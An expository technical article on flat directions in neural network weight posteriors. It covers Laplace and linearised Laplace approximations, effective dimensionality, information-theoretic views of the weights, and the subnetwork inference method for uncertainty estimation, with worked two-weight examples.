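# Flat directions in neural network posteriors and how much information the weights carry

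## Weights, posteriors and flat directions

A neural network is a function controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to a set of known examples, and the training loss measures the remaining error. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training data, so some changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. A flat direction is a change of this kind, usually one that moves many weights together in fixed proportions. Researchers call the presence of flat directions degeneracy.

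Flat directions affect how much we should trust a network's output. Two weight settings that fit the training data equally well can produce different outputs for a new input, and a single trained network does not show this difference. Bayesian statistics can measure it by keeping a probability distribution over the weights instead of one setting. For a network of practical size, that distribution is too large to store, so any approximation has to leave something out. Researchers disagree mainly about whether to discard flat directions first or last.

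### From weights to predictive variance

The calculation begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before anyone has looked at the data. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero that gives every weight the same variance, 1/α, and no correlation with the others. The number α is the prior precision (precision is the inverse of variance). The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed outputs D given a weight setting w. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, up to a constant:

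$$p(w \mid D)\;\propto\;p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The weights with the highest posterior density are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, written ŵ below. Ordinary training already searches for this estimate, because the common losses are negative log-likelihoods and weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, is the negative log of a Gaussian prior (Immer, 2020, *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*).

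To predict with the whole posterior, one draws many weight settings from it and runs the network with each on a new input x. The variance of the outputs is the predictive variance at x. The figures below leave out observation noise, which adds to the spread of future measurements but does not come from the weights. Predictive variance is different from the variance of individual weights, because a very uncertain weight may have no effect on the output at x, and small uncertainties in many weights can add up to a large uncertainty there.

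Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so most methods fit a Gaussian to it. For a network with D weights, the Gaussian's full covariance matrix is D × D, with a variance for each weight and a covariance for each pair. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) uses image models with up to 28 million weights. For the largest, the matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or three petabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would take on the order of D³ operations, about 10²². For a model with a billion weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries.

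The mean-field approximation treats all weights as independent and keeps only the D variances of the covariance matrix. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) instead proposed giving a full covariance to a small subset of weights, under 1% of them in their experiments, and fixing the rest at their trained values.

### Curvature and the Laplace approximation

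The data constrain the weights more tightly when the loss rises more steeply around ŵ. The Hessian, H, is the D × D matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are D mutually perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along it. Near a minimum, a step of length s along an eigenvector raises the loss by about λs²/2. A direction is flat if its eigenvalue is close to zero.

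The Laplace approximation turns this curvature into a Gaussian. At the MAP estimate the log posterior has zero gradient, so its second-order Taylor expansion there contains only a constant and a quadratic term, and the exponential of a downward-curving quadratic is a Gaussian:

$$q(w)=\mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\ (H+\alpha I)^{-1}\big)$$

Here H is the curvature of the data loss at ŵ, and αI is the curvature that the prior adds, where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the variance is 1/(λ + α). A direction with no curvature in the data loss keeps its prior variance of 1/α, because the data provide no information about it. Flatness is therefore relative to the prior. With α = 1, an eigenvalue of 0.01 gives a variance of 0.99, so that direction is practically as undetermined as one with an eigenvalue of zero. Effective dimensionality, a count of the directions that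 the data have determined, also compares λ with α.

The Hessian itself is awkward to use. Immer lists the problems: it is very expensive to compute, it does not exist everywhere for networks built from ReLU units (a ReLU passes a positive input through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise), and at the point where training stops the log posterior may still curve upwards in some directions, in which case the formula gives no valid Gaussian. The standard substitute needs only first derivatives. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs at x with respect to its weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. Stacking the Jacobians of all N training inputs gives a taller matrix J with N × O rows, where O is the number of outputs. The Hessian then splits into two parts:

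$$H \;=\; J^{\top}\Lambda J\;-\;\sum_{n,k} r_{nk}\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_n)$$

Λ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², it is diagonal with entries 1/σ². The r terms are the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted outputs (divided by σ² in the Gaussian case). They multiply the second derivatives of the network. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is the Hessian without these residual terms. It has no negative eigenvalues, and it equals the Hessian when the residuals are zero or the network is linear in its weights.

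The kernel, or null space, of J is the set of weight changes v for which Jv = 0. Adding such a v to the weights does not change any training prediction to first order. Any v in the kernel of J has zero curvature under the GGN, and for regression the converse holds. In classification the GGN has extra null directions, because raising all the class scores by the same amount does not change the predicted probabilities.

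Dropping the second part of the Hessian has the same effect as replacing the network by its first-order expansion around ŵ:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,\hat w)+J(x)\,(w-\hat w)$$

The linearised Laplace approximation uses this expansion for the predictions as well. Its covariance and its predictive variance are

$$\Sigma=(J^{\top}\Lambda J+\alpha I)^{-1},\qquad V(x)=J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}$$

and its mean prediction in regression is the trained network's own output. With Gaussian noise, this Σ is the exact posterior covariance of the linearised network. Daxberger and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which f_lin gave better predictions than the original network did with the same Gaussian over its weights.

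### Two weights, worked by hand

Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is linear in its weights, so that both Laplace formulas are exact. Give each weight a prior variance of 1. Make one observation, at x = (1, 1), with noise variance 0.01. The Jacobian there is (1, 1), Λ is 100, and the precision matrix of the posterior is

$$100\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}$$

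Its eigenvalues are 201 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The observation fixes the sum of the weights to within a small error but carries no information about their difference, so (1, −1) spans the kernel. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the training prediction unchanged. Neither weight is flat by itself, because changing either one alone by 0.1 shifts the training prediction by 0.1, which is one standard deviation of the noise.

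Inverting the matrix gives each weight a variance of 0.50 and the pair a correlation of −0.99. The table compares this full posterior with three that take less computation.

| Posterior | Predictive variance at (1, 1), the training input | Predictive variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0.00995 | 2 |
| Independent weights, variances from the inverse of the precision diagonal (1/101 each) | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
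| Independent weights, true marginal variances (0.50 each) | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| w₂ frozen at its trained value | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Under the full posterior, the prediction at (1, −1) has a variance of 2, the same as under the prior. Both versions with independent weights are mean-field approximations. The first uses 1/101, the variance of w₁ given w₂, for both weights. It overstates the predictive variance at the training input by a factor of two and understates it at (1, −1) about a hundredfold. The second uses the marginal variances, which are correct for each weight separately but overstate the predictive variance at the training input about a hundredfold. No choice of the two variances can match the full posterior at both inputs, because the predictive variance with independent weights is the first variance times x₁² plus the second times x₂², which is the same at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

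Freezing w₂ barely changes the variance at the training input, but leaves only half a percent of it at (1, −1). Daxberger and colleagues also multiply the prior precision by the fraction of weights they keep, which halves it here and gives a variance of 1/100.5 = 0.00995 at both inputs. That is exactly right at the training input, but the variance at (1, −1) should be 2. The table illustrates the dispute over flat directions. Someone who tests the frozen model only on inputs like the training data will find no fault with it, even though it has lost almost all of its uncertainty on inputs like (1, −1).

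### Where flat directions come from

One cause of flat directions is exact symmetry in the network's design. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight setting but not the function. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings. These swaps produce separate copies of a solution and do not by themselves make any direction around a copy flat. Splitting a neuron into two identical ones does create a flat direction, because dividing the original outgoing weight between them in different proportions gives a continuous family of weight settings with the same function.

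ReLU neurons have a continuous symmetry: multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant added to its input) by a positive number t and dividing its outgoing weights by t leaves the function unchanged. Each ReLU neuron therefore supplies one flat direction. These directions are few compared with the dimensions of weight space, since a neuron with a thousand incoming weights supplies only one for every thousand or so dimensions.

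Linearised predictions behave better because the family of equivalent settings is curved. For example, a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a·max(bx, 0), trained to a = b = 1, outputs x for every positive x. The settings (a, b) = (1/t, t), with t positive, all give the same function. They form a curve whose tangent at a = b = 1 is the direction (1, −1), which lies in the kernel. With a prior variance of 1, a step of (1, −1) is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is ordinary for a draw from the Laplace posterior. It moves the weights to a = 2, b = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input. The linearised network at the same setting still outputs x for every positive x.

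A second cause is too few observations. The stacked Jacobian has N × O rows, so the rank of the GGN, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, is at most N × O. With D weights, the kernel has at least D − NO dimensions. Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, made an early version of this argument that does not require linearising the network. Fitting N data points exactly imposes N equations on K weights. If polynomials replace the ReLUs and the equations have a solution, the complex solutions form a set of dimension at least K − N. They also trained a convolutional network to the bottom of its loss, added noise to each layer's weights at a tenth of that layer's spread, and resumed training. Four repeats ended at four different solutions. A large connected set of solutions would produce that result, although the experiment does not measure the set's dimension.

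The rank bound guarantees a kernel only when a network has more weights than its Jacobian has rows, and the Jacobian has one row for each output on each data point. Liao and Poggio's network had 188,810 weights and was trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With ten outputs per image, its Jacobian has 500,000 rows, so the bound does not guarantee a kernel. A 28-million-weight model trained on the same images would have a kernel of at least 27.5 million dimensions. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and a thousand classes, that model's Jacobian would have over a billion rows, so the guarantee would no longer hold. The model may still be very flat, because similar inputs have similar Jacobians and add little curvature in new directions. Miani and colleagues note that the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of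 the GGN easily exceeds a million. The row count doesn't determine how flat such a model is, so its flatness has to be measured.

Inactive units are the third cause. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training input, small changes to its incoming or outgoing weights have no effect on the training loss. Unlike the flat direction in the two-weight example, these lie along individual weights, so an approximation that treats weights as independent represents them exactly. They can still affect predictions outside the range of the training inputs. Suppose a neuron computes max(x − 3, 0) and all the training inputs lie between −2 and 2. Its outgoing weight keeps its prior variance, say 1. That weight adds nothing to the predictive variance at x = 2 but adds (5 − 3)² = 4 at x = 5.

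### Flat everywhere, or only on the training data

Rescaling a ReLU neuron does not change the network's output at any input, so the corresponding flat direction satisfies J(x)v = 0 for every x. The weights are non-identifiable along this direction, meaning that different weights give the same function and no amount of data can distinguish between them. But for the inactive neuron's outgoing weight, J(x)v = 0 holds only on the training inputs, and one new observation at x = 5 would start to determine the weight. In the two-weight example, a second observation at (1, −1) with the same noise would raise the precision along the flat direction from 1 to 201 and reduce the predictive variance at that input from 2 to 0.00995.

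The two cases can have the same posterior over the weights. The model f(x) = w₁x + w₂x, with a single number x as input, has the Jacobian (1, 1) at x = 1, the same as at the training input in the original example. One observation there, with the same prior and noise, therefore gives an identical covariance matrix, with variances of 0.50, a correlation of −0.99 and a variance of 1 along the weight direction (1, −1). But the output now depends only on the sum of the weights, so the predictive variance is 0.00995x² at every input. Freezing w₂ changes this only to 0.0099x², whereas in the original example it removed nearly all the uncertainty at the input (1, −1). The two cases differ in the Jacobian at inputs outside the training set, which is not available to a method that uses only the training loss and its curvature.

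Real networks have both kinds of direction in unknown proportions. They also have many intermediate directions, which change the output only slightly or only on unlikely inputs. A network with a large kernel on the training data can therefore have anywhere from almost no hidden predictive uncertainty to a great deal.

### Flat directions and flat minima

A flat minimum is a whole solution around which the loss rises slowly in all or most directions, whereas a flat direction is only one direction at one point. A solution with millions of flat directions can still be very sharp along the rest. Researchers use the term "flat minimum" when debating why some trained networks do better than others on new data. Liao and Poggio, for instance, thought flat minima likely to generalise better than sharp ones.

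The one-neuron network shows that a minimum's sharpness can change without changing the function. With one training input at x = 1 and noise variance 1, its GGN has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The second eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. The network computes the same function at both settings and has one flat direction at each, but by this measure the second minimum is about fifty times sharper.

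## The view that flat directions can be ignored

Because the data carry no information about flat directions, one can leave them out of the approximate posterior. On this view, a network with millions of weights uses far fewer directions to fit its data, and the others contain no information about the function it computes. An approximation can then model only the directions the data determine and fix the rest at their trained values. For the 28-million-weight image model, storing the 200 steepest eigenvectors takes about 22 gigabytes, while the full covariance matrix would take petabytes.

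The view that flat directions can be ignored does not imply that any particular weight is unimportant, because the same weight can contribute to both flat and tightly determined directions.

### Counting the determined directions

The count behind this view goes back to MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, who credited the framework to Gull and Skilling. MacKay was fitting curves to noisy points and wanted to choose the prior precision α from the data. He looked for the α with the highest evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all weight settings under the prior. At that value, α times the squared length of the fitted weight vector equals

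$$\gamma=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

where λᵢ is the curvature of the data loss along the i-th eigenvector. Each term lies between 0 and 1. A direction much steeper than the prior contributes nearly 1, a direction with λ = α contributes a half, and a flat direction contributes 0. MacKay called γ the number of good parameter measurements. It also measures how much noise a model absorbs. At the most probable noise level, the squared misfit to N points, in units of the noise variance, is N − γ. Ordinary least squares would use N minus the total number of weights, but a poorly determined direction fits no noise.

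MacKay's own examples show how little the number of weights can matter. On a set of 37 points, the evidence for polynomial models peaked at 38 coefficients and then declined, because further terms let the curve take new shapes. He also fitted radial basis functions, identical bumps spaced evenly along the axis, and adding more of these brought no penalty. With the width of the bumps fixed, packing them more closely hardly changes which curves the model can produce, so the extra weights add flat directions that have almost no effect at any input.

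MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, applied the same count to neural networks. Nearly three decades later, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, made it the centre of an account of modern networks, under the name effective dimensionality. For a Hessian H with eigenvalues λᵢ and a constant z > 0, the definition is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(H,z)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

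Setting z to the prior precision gives MacKay's γ. In the two-weight example, where the data loss has curvatures of 200 and 0, the effective dimensionality is 0.995. In a linear model, the same sum also measures how much the posterior contracts, because the total variance of the weights falls by N_eff times the prior variance of one weight.

### Two theorems about linear models

Maddox and colleagues proved two results for models that are linear in their weights, with the usual Gaussian prior and fewer observations (n) than weights (k). Φ is the n × k matrix with one row of input features per observation, and it is also the model's Jacobian.

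The first theorem shows that the posterior variance equals the prior variance in at least k − n mutually perpendicular directions. Φ has only n rows, so ΦᵀΦ has at least k − n eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, and the data add no precision along them. A model with a million weights and a thousand observations therefore has at least 999,000 such directions.

The second theorem is that adding any combination u of those k − n directions to the weights leaves every training prediction unchanged, however large u is. Because ΦᵀΦu = 0, the squared length of Φu is uᵀΦᵀΦu = 0, so Φu = 0 and Φ(w + u) = Φw. Both theorems extend to generalised linear models such as logistic regression, which pass the linear output through a fixed function, because their likelihood also depends on the weights only through Φw.

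Maddox and colleagues concluded that a method could save computation and improve its approximation by ignoring directions in which the posterior is the same as the prior. They thought this helped explain why inference restricted to a low-dimensional subspace works in practice.

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the theorems apply exactly only to its linearised version, with the stacked Jacobian in place of Φ. To test whether the posterior of a full network contracts in the same way, Maddox and colleagues took posterior samples of the weights of a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using the No-U-Turn sampler, which does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian. As they added observations, the effective dimensionality of the posterior covariance fell and that of the Hessian rose, as in linear regression.

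### How many bits a direction gains

In the linear-Gaussian case, the claim that a flat direction contains no information is exact. The uncertainty of a Gaussian with variance v, measured as entropy, is ½ log₂(2πev) bits. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the data reduce the variance from 1/α to 1/(λ + α), so the information gained is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

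A direction carries 3.8 bits when the ratio of its curvature to the prior precision is 200, half a bit when the ratio is 1, and none when the direction is flat. MacKay derived the same quantity from what he called the Occam factor, which is the volume of weight space that is plausible after seeing the data divided by the volume that was plausible before. He interpreted its logarithm as the information gained about the model. A flat direction does not shrink the volume, so it adds no penalty for complexity.

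Information grows slowly with curvature. Even a direction with a ratio of a million contributes only about 10 bits, so the total depends mostly on how many directions the data determine. But many nearly flat directions can also add up. A direction with a ratio of 0.01 contributes 0.007 bits, and a million of them contribute about 7,200 bits, as much as nearly 1,900 directions with a ratio of 200. Under the formula, exactly flat directions can therefore be ignored, but whether nearly flat ones can be depends on how many there are.

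In a regular model with d parameters, all of which the data can determine, the mutual information I between parameters and data (the average information gained, here with natural logarithms) grows like (d/2) log n. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, therefore defined the effective dimension as 2I/log n, which tends to d in such a model. In Gaussian regression, directions outside the range of the observed inputs add nothing to the effective dimension. A model with infinitely many parameters can also have a finite effective dimension. If the signal-to-noise ratio of the j-th direction falls like 1/j², the information grows only like the square root of n.

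Banerjee also showed that, in Gaussian regression, 2I increases with the logarithm of the prior variance at a rate exactly equal to the older count, N_eff. Both measures are zero for a flat direction. They differ for steep directions because, as a direction gets steeper, its contribution to N_eff levels off at 1 while its information keeps growing.

### The cost of describing the weights

A related argument treats learning as compression. A good model should make it possible to send the data in a short message, and the message has to include the model. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp worked out how much a network's weights add to the length of such a message. The sender and receiver both know the inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender transmits the weights and the network's errors,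 and the receiver adds the errors to the network's outputs to recover the correct ones.

Much of the message length needed to send precise weights can be recovered. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw each weight from its posterior Q, then encodes the weight with a prior P that both sides agreed on beforehand. After decoding the data, the receiver can run the same learning algorithm to obtain Q and work out which random bits the sender used. Since the receiver now has those bits too, they are subtracted from the message length. The net length for a weight is the average of log Q(w)/P(w) over draws from Q, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the posterior equals the prior, the net length is zero.

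Hinton and van Camp treated the weights as independent, so their code uses bits on flat directions that combine several weights. In the two-weight example, the shortest message that encodes the weights independently is 2.8 bits longer than one that encodes them jointly.

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) similarly argued that if a weight can move a long way without changing the outputs much, a few bits are enough to specify it. They surrounded a solution with the largest box in which the outputs stay within a small tolerance, and trained networks to have both a low error and a large box. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, this beat ordinary training in all ten paired runs. Its error rate was at most 0.25 percentage points above the best achievable, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ordinary training. However, the edges of the box are parallel to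 the weight axes, so a flat direction diagonal to those axes does little to enlarge it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also defined the box using all possible inputs but computed it from the training inputs alone.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) proposed measuring a network's complexity by how much information its weights contain about the training set, instead of by the number of weights. It proved that, at a minimum of the loss, this information has an upper bound that rises with the logarithm of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This bound supports ignoring flat directions less strongly than the bits-per-direction formula does. It contains an arbitrary constant, because the paper's prior does not integrate to one, so it does not give an absolute number of bits. It also depends on the eigenvalues only through their sum, so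 a minimum with a few steep directions and millions of flat ones can have the same bound as one that curves gently in every direction.

Achille and Soatto also trained networks with a penalty on this information. The amount a network needed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 grew in proportion to the number of images, but with the real labels it levelled off. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) presented experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data even after counting the bits needed to encode the weights.

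### Moving trained networks along their flat directions

Maddox and colleagues tested the view by moving trained networks along their flattest directions. Their first network classified 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a pattern in the plane in which the classes spiral around each other. It had five hidden layers of 20 units and 2,181 weights, few enough to compute every eigenvector of the Hessian. They took a random step within the space spanned by the 500 flattest eigenvectors, with a length of about 10, half that of the weight vector. The classifier still gave every point the same label. A step of only 0.1 within the space spanned by the three steepest eigenvectors moved the boundary between the classes substantially.

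Maddox and colleagues then trained a convolutional network with about 62,000 weights on CIFAR-10. As with Liao and Poggio's larger network, the rank bound does not guarantee that this network has any flat directions. They computed the top 200 eigenvectors and perturbed the weights within the space spanned by the others. Over the range of steps they tried, more than 99% of both the training and the test images kept their predicted labels. This is the best evidence for the view, because it covers new images and all but 200 dimensions of weight space.

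The tests support only limited conclusions about uncertainty, for two reasons. First, labels are a coarse measure, since the predicted probability of a class can fall from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing the label. Second, the steps may be shorter than typical draws from the posterior. Along 500 flat directions, a draw has a typical length of √500 times the prior standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1, that is about 22, more than twice the step in the Swiss-roll test. For their larger image networks, Maddox and colleagues equated the weight decay with a prior variance of about 1,000, which would make the draws about thirty times longer. They claimed only that the functions stay the same for steps up to half the length of the weight vector, and noted that the loss eventually becomes large even in flat directions. A posterior that gives these directions their full prior variance may therefore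 extend well beyond the region they tested.

### Predicting performance on new data

If only determined directions matter, effective dimensionality should be a better guide to overfitting than the number of weights. Maddox and colleagues tested this on double descent, a pattern in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, at different widths on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes. Among the networks wide enough to bring the training loss near zero, wider ones had a lower effective dimensionality and a lower test loss, despite having more weights. They attributed this to flat regions filling more of weight space as networks grow, which makes those regions easier to find during training.

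They estimated each effective dimensionality from about 100 of the largest eigenvalues. Every term in the sum is below 1, so no estimate could exceed about 100, however many weights the network had. They acknowledged some bias but expected the missing eigenvalues to contribute negligibly. In a network with millions of weights, that might not be true. Ten million directions with eigenvalues at a thousandth of z would add about 10,000 to the sum. The result is therefore better supported as a finding about the steepest part of the spectrum than as a count of all the determined directions. For networks of up to 6,000 weights, they computed every eigenvalue. Effective dimensionality then followed a clear double descent as they varied the depth, but varying the width produced no double descent.

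The table gives the correlation of test loss with effective dimensionality, the path-norm and a PAC-Bayes measure, among networks with a training loss below 0.1. The path-norm depends only on the sizes of the weights along the paths from input to output. The PAC-Bayes measure is higher when it takes less random noise in the weights to raise the training error by a set amount.

| Networks trained on CIFAR-100 | Effective dimensionality | Logarithm of path-norm | PAC-Bayes sharpness |
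|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, varying width | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.84 |
| Convolutional networks, varying width and depth | 0.93 | 0.98 | −0.86 |
| ResNet-18, varying width, 20% of labels corrupted | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Effective dimensionality does much better than the PAC-Bayes measure, whose correlation has the wrong sign in two of the three comparisons. But the logarithm of the path-norm, which does not involve curvature, does as well or better in every row. Maddox and colleagues objected that this measure is sensitive to the sizes of the models compared and does not explain why a network generalises. Even so, because the path-norm does so well, the correlations alone are weak evidence that flat directions explain good performance.

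### The rescaling objection

Effective dimensionality also has a weakness that comes from the Hessian: it can change when the weights are rescaled, even if the function stays the same. Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to flatness measures in 2017. For example, the one-neuron network a·max(bx, 0) computes the same function at a = b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1, but its non-zero curvature rises from 2 to about 100. With α = 1, its effective dimensionality rises from 0.67 to 0.99, and the result of the bits-per-direction formula rises from 0.8 to 3.3 bits.

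Maddox and colleagues responded by comparing only models with the same parameterisation. This rules out comparisons between networks that use different coordinates for the weights, but it still allows comparing the two settings of the one-neuron network, which share a parameterisation. Weight decay is a better defence here. It penalises the squared length of the weights, which is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second, so the second cannot be the MAP estimate.

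The defence fails for networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard spread. Doubling the weights that feed into such a unit leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature along them by four. Shrinking these weights therefore always reduces the weight decay penalty, and their final scale depends on how training was run. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, so differences in effective dimensionality between them may partly reflect differences in weight scale.

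Achille and Soatto avoided a contradiction with Dinh and colleagues because their bound implies that a flat minimum must have low information, but still allows a minimum with low information to be sharp. Banerjee's definition avoids the problem altogether because mutual information does not change under any one-to-one change of coordinates, provided the prior changes with them. It is also an average over the prior and the possible data, so it does not depend on which of several equivalent settings training reaches. However, mutual information has simple formulas in linear-Gaussian models but no equally simple one for neural networks.

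### Predictions away from the training data

A more serious difficulty is that both theorems concern predictions at the training inputs. For a linearised network with a single output, the predictive variance at any input x is a sum over the eigenvectors vᵢ of the GGN:

$$V(x)=\sum_i\frac{(J(x)\,v_i)^2}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

Ignoring the flat directions removes the terms with λᵢ = 0 from the predictive variance. This changes nothing at a training input, where J(x)vᵢ = 0. But at other inputs J(x)vᵢ can take any value, and these terms have the largest possible multiplier, 1/α. Small effects can also add up. With α = 1, a million flat directions that each change the output by 0.001 per unit step add 1 to the predictive variance.

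MacKay accounted for flat directions when he computed uncertainty. His error bars used the inverse of the full Hessian, including the prior's contribution, and they widened where the data were sparse. He also warned against extending γ, the count of determined parameters, to new inputs. John Moody had proposed using this count to estimate the error on new data. MacKay pointed out that the estimate's derivation assumes the new inputs will fall exactly where the training inputs did, and that this assumption breaks down for over-parameterised models.

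Maddox and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10's test images. These come from the same source as the training images, so the network's Jacobians on them probably resemble its Jacobians on the training images. The results make it plausible that flat directions have little effect on the predicted labels for such inputs. Maddox and colleagues did not test inputs unlike the training data, where the deleted terms could be large.

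## The view that a small subset of weights is enough

If the data determine only a few directions, a small fraction of the weights might be enough to capture a network's uncertainty. Daxberger and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called the method subnetwork inference. They expected it to work because Maddox and colleagues had found many directions that leave a network's predictions unchanged, and other researchers had deleted most of a network's weights without losing accuracy. In the slides for their 2021 conference talk, Daxberger and colleagues concluded that a small subnetwork can preserve both a network's accuracy and its uncertainty.

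Neither reason is conclusive. Deleting weights tests accuracy but doesn't measure uncertainty. A network can also have a flat direction without having a flat weight, as in the two-weight example. Working with weights does have a practical advantage, because a list of indices describes a subset, whereas describing a single direction takes as many numbers as the network has weights.

### Fitting a posterior to part of a network

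The method starts from an ordinary trained network with D weights. It selects S of them and computes the GGN for those alone, an S × S matrix instead of a D × D one. Adding the prior precision and inverting the result gives a Gaussian with a full covariance over the selected weights. The other D − S weights stay at their trained values. Predictions come from the linearised network, with only the selected weights allowed to vary:

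$$V_S(x)=J_S(x)\,(J_S^{\top}\Lambda J_S+\alpha_S I)^{-1}J_S(x)^{\top}$$

J_S contains the Jacobian's columns for the selected weights, and α_S is their prior precision. In regression, the mean prediction is still the trained network's output. In classification, the method divides each class score by √(1 + πV/8), where V is the predictive variance of that score. Greater uncertainty therefore brings the class probabilities closer together, but accuracy hardly changes.

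Freezing a weight sets its variance to zero but keeps its trained value, whereas pruning sets the weight itself to zero. People who prune try to preserve the network's predictions. If training sets both weights in the two-weight example to 0.5, the output at (1, 1) is 1. Pruning w₂ halves that output, while freezing w₂ leaves it at 1 and changes only the uncertainty around it. Daxberger and colleagues described the two techniques as complementary.

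### Keeping the weights with the largest variances

Ideally, one would choose the subset whose predictions come closest to those of the full posterior. Daxberger and colleagues considered it too difficult to compare predictions over all possible inputs, so they compared distributions over the weights instead. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is of no use here, because it isn't well defined when one of the distributions gives some weights no variance at all. They used the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with the same mean and covariances A and B, it is

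$$W_2^2=\mathrm{Tr}\Big(A+B-2\,(B^{1/2}AB^{1/2})^{1/2}\Big)$$

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A is the covariance of the full posterior, and B is the covariance of the subset, with zeros in the rows and columns of the frozen weights.

Minimising this distance exactly would mean searching through all possible subsets, because the contribution of each weight depends on which others are in the subset. Daxberger and colleagues therefore assumed, for the selection step only, that the weights are independent. A is then diagonal, with the variance σ_d² of each weight as its entries, and B has the same entry for a selected weight and zero for a frozen one. A selected weight contributes σ_d² + σ_d² − 2σ_d² = 0 to the distance, and a frozen weight contributes σ_d². The total is the sum of the frozen weights' variances:

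$$W_2^2\approx\sum_{d\ \text{frozen}}\sigma_d^2$$

To make this as small as possible, one freezes the weights with the smallest variances and keeps the S weights with the largest.

The variances need a further approximation, because computing them exactly would require inverting the full D × D precision matrix. One option is diagonal Laplace, which takes the reciprocal of each diagonal entry of that matrix. Another is SWAG, which estimates a weight's variance from how much the weight moves late in training.

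In deriving the distance, Daxberger and colleagues treated the inverse of the S × S block as equal to the matching block of the full inverse. This relies on the independence assumption, because the two are equal only if the selected weights are uncorrelated with the frozen ones. In the two-weight example, w₁ has a variance of 0.50 in the full inverse, but inverting its own block gives 1/101, or 0.0099. So a weight selected for its large variance can lose 98% of that variance when the method freezes the weights it is correlated with.

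### Rescaling the prior precision

Freezing weights removes uncertainty even before the network sees any data. In a linearised network with one output, the prior variance of the output at x is the sum of the squared Jacobian entries at x, divided by the prior precision α. Freezing D − S of the D weights drops their terms from the sum. To compensate, Daxberger and colleagues multiply the prior precision by S/D, which gives each selected weight a larger prior variance. This restores the output's prior variance if the squared Jacobian entries of the selected weights have the same average as those of all D weights.

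In the two-weight example, freezing w₂ reduces the prior variance of the output at (1, 1) from 2 to 1, and halving the prior precision of w₁ brings it back to 2. The observation then adds 100 to the output's prior precision of ½ in both models, so both have a predictive variance of 1/100.5 at the training input.

The prior variance at (1, −1) is also 2 in both models, but their predictions there differ after the observation because their outputs at the two inputs covary differently. In the full model, the sum and difference of the weights are uncorrelated under the prior, so observing the sum gives no information about the difference. With w₂ frozen, both outputs vary only with w₁, so the observation determines both. Rescaling can correct the prior variance at each input separately but not the covariances between inputs, which control how much an observation at one input changes the predictions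 at others.

The method also needs a sensible α for the full network, but choosing one properly would usually require the full posterior, which the method was meant to avoid. Daxberger and colleagues recommended choosing α by cross-validation with the subnetwork.

### Results on small networks

Daxberger and colleagues first tried the method on a network small enough for full inference, with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and 2,600 weights. They trained it on two clusters of points along a line. The gap between the clusters tests the posterior well, because a good posterior should be less certain there than at the training points. They compared subsets of 50%, 3% and 1% of the weights (1,300, 78 and 26) with a full covariance over all the weights, a diagonal covariance, and a full covariance over only the last layer.

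The subsets kept more of the uncertainty in the gap than the diagonal or last-layer posteriors did. Even randomly chosen subsets kept some of it, although choosing the weights with the largest variance kept more with a smaller subset. This is encouraging because the gap contains no data and flat directions can matter there. But the evidence is a visual comparison of error bars on one small dataset with one input dimension.

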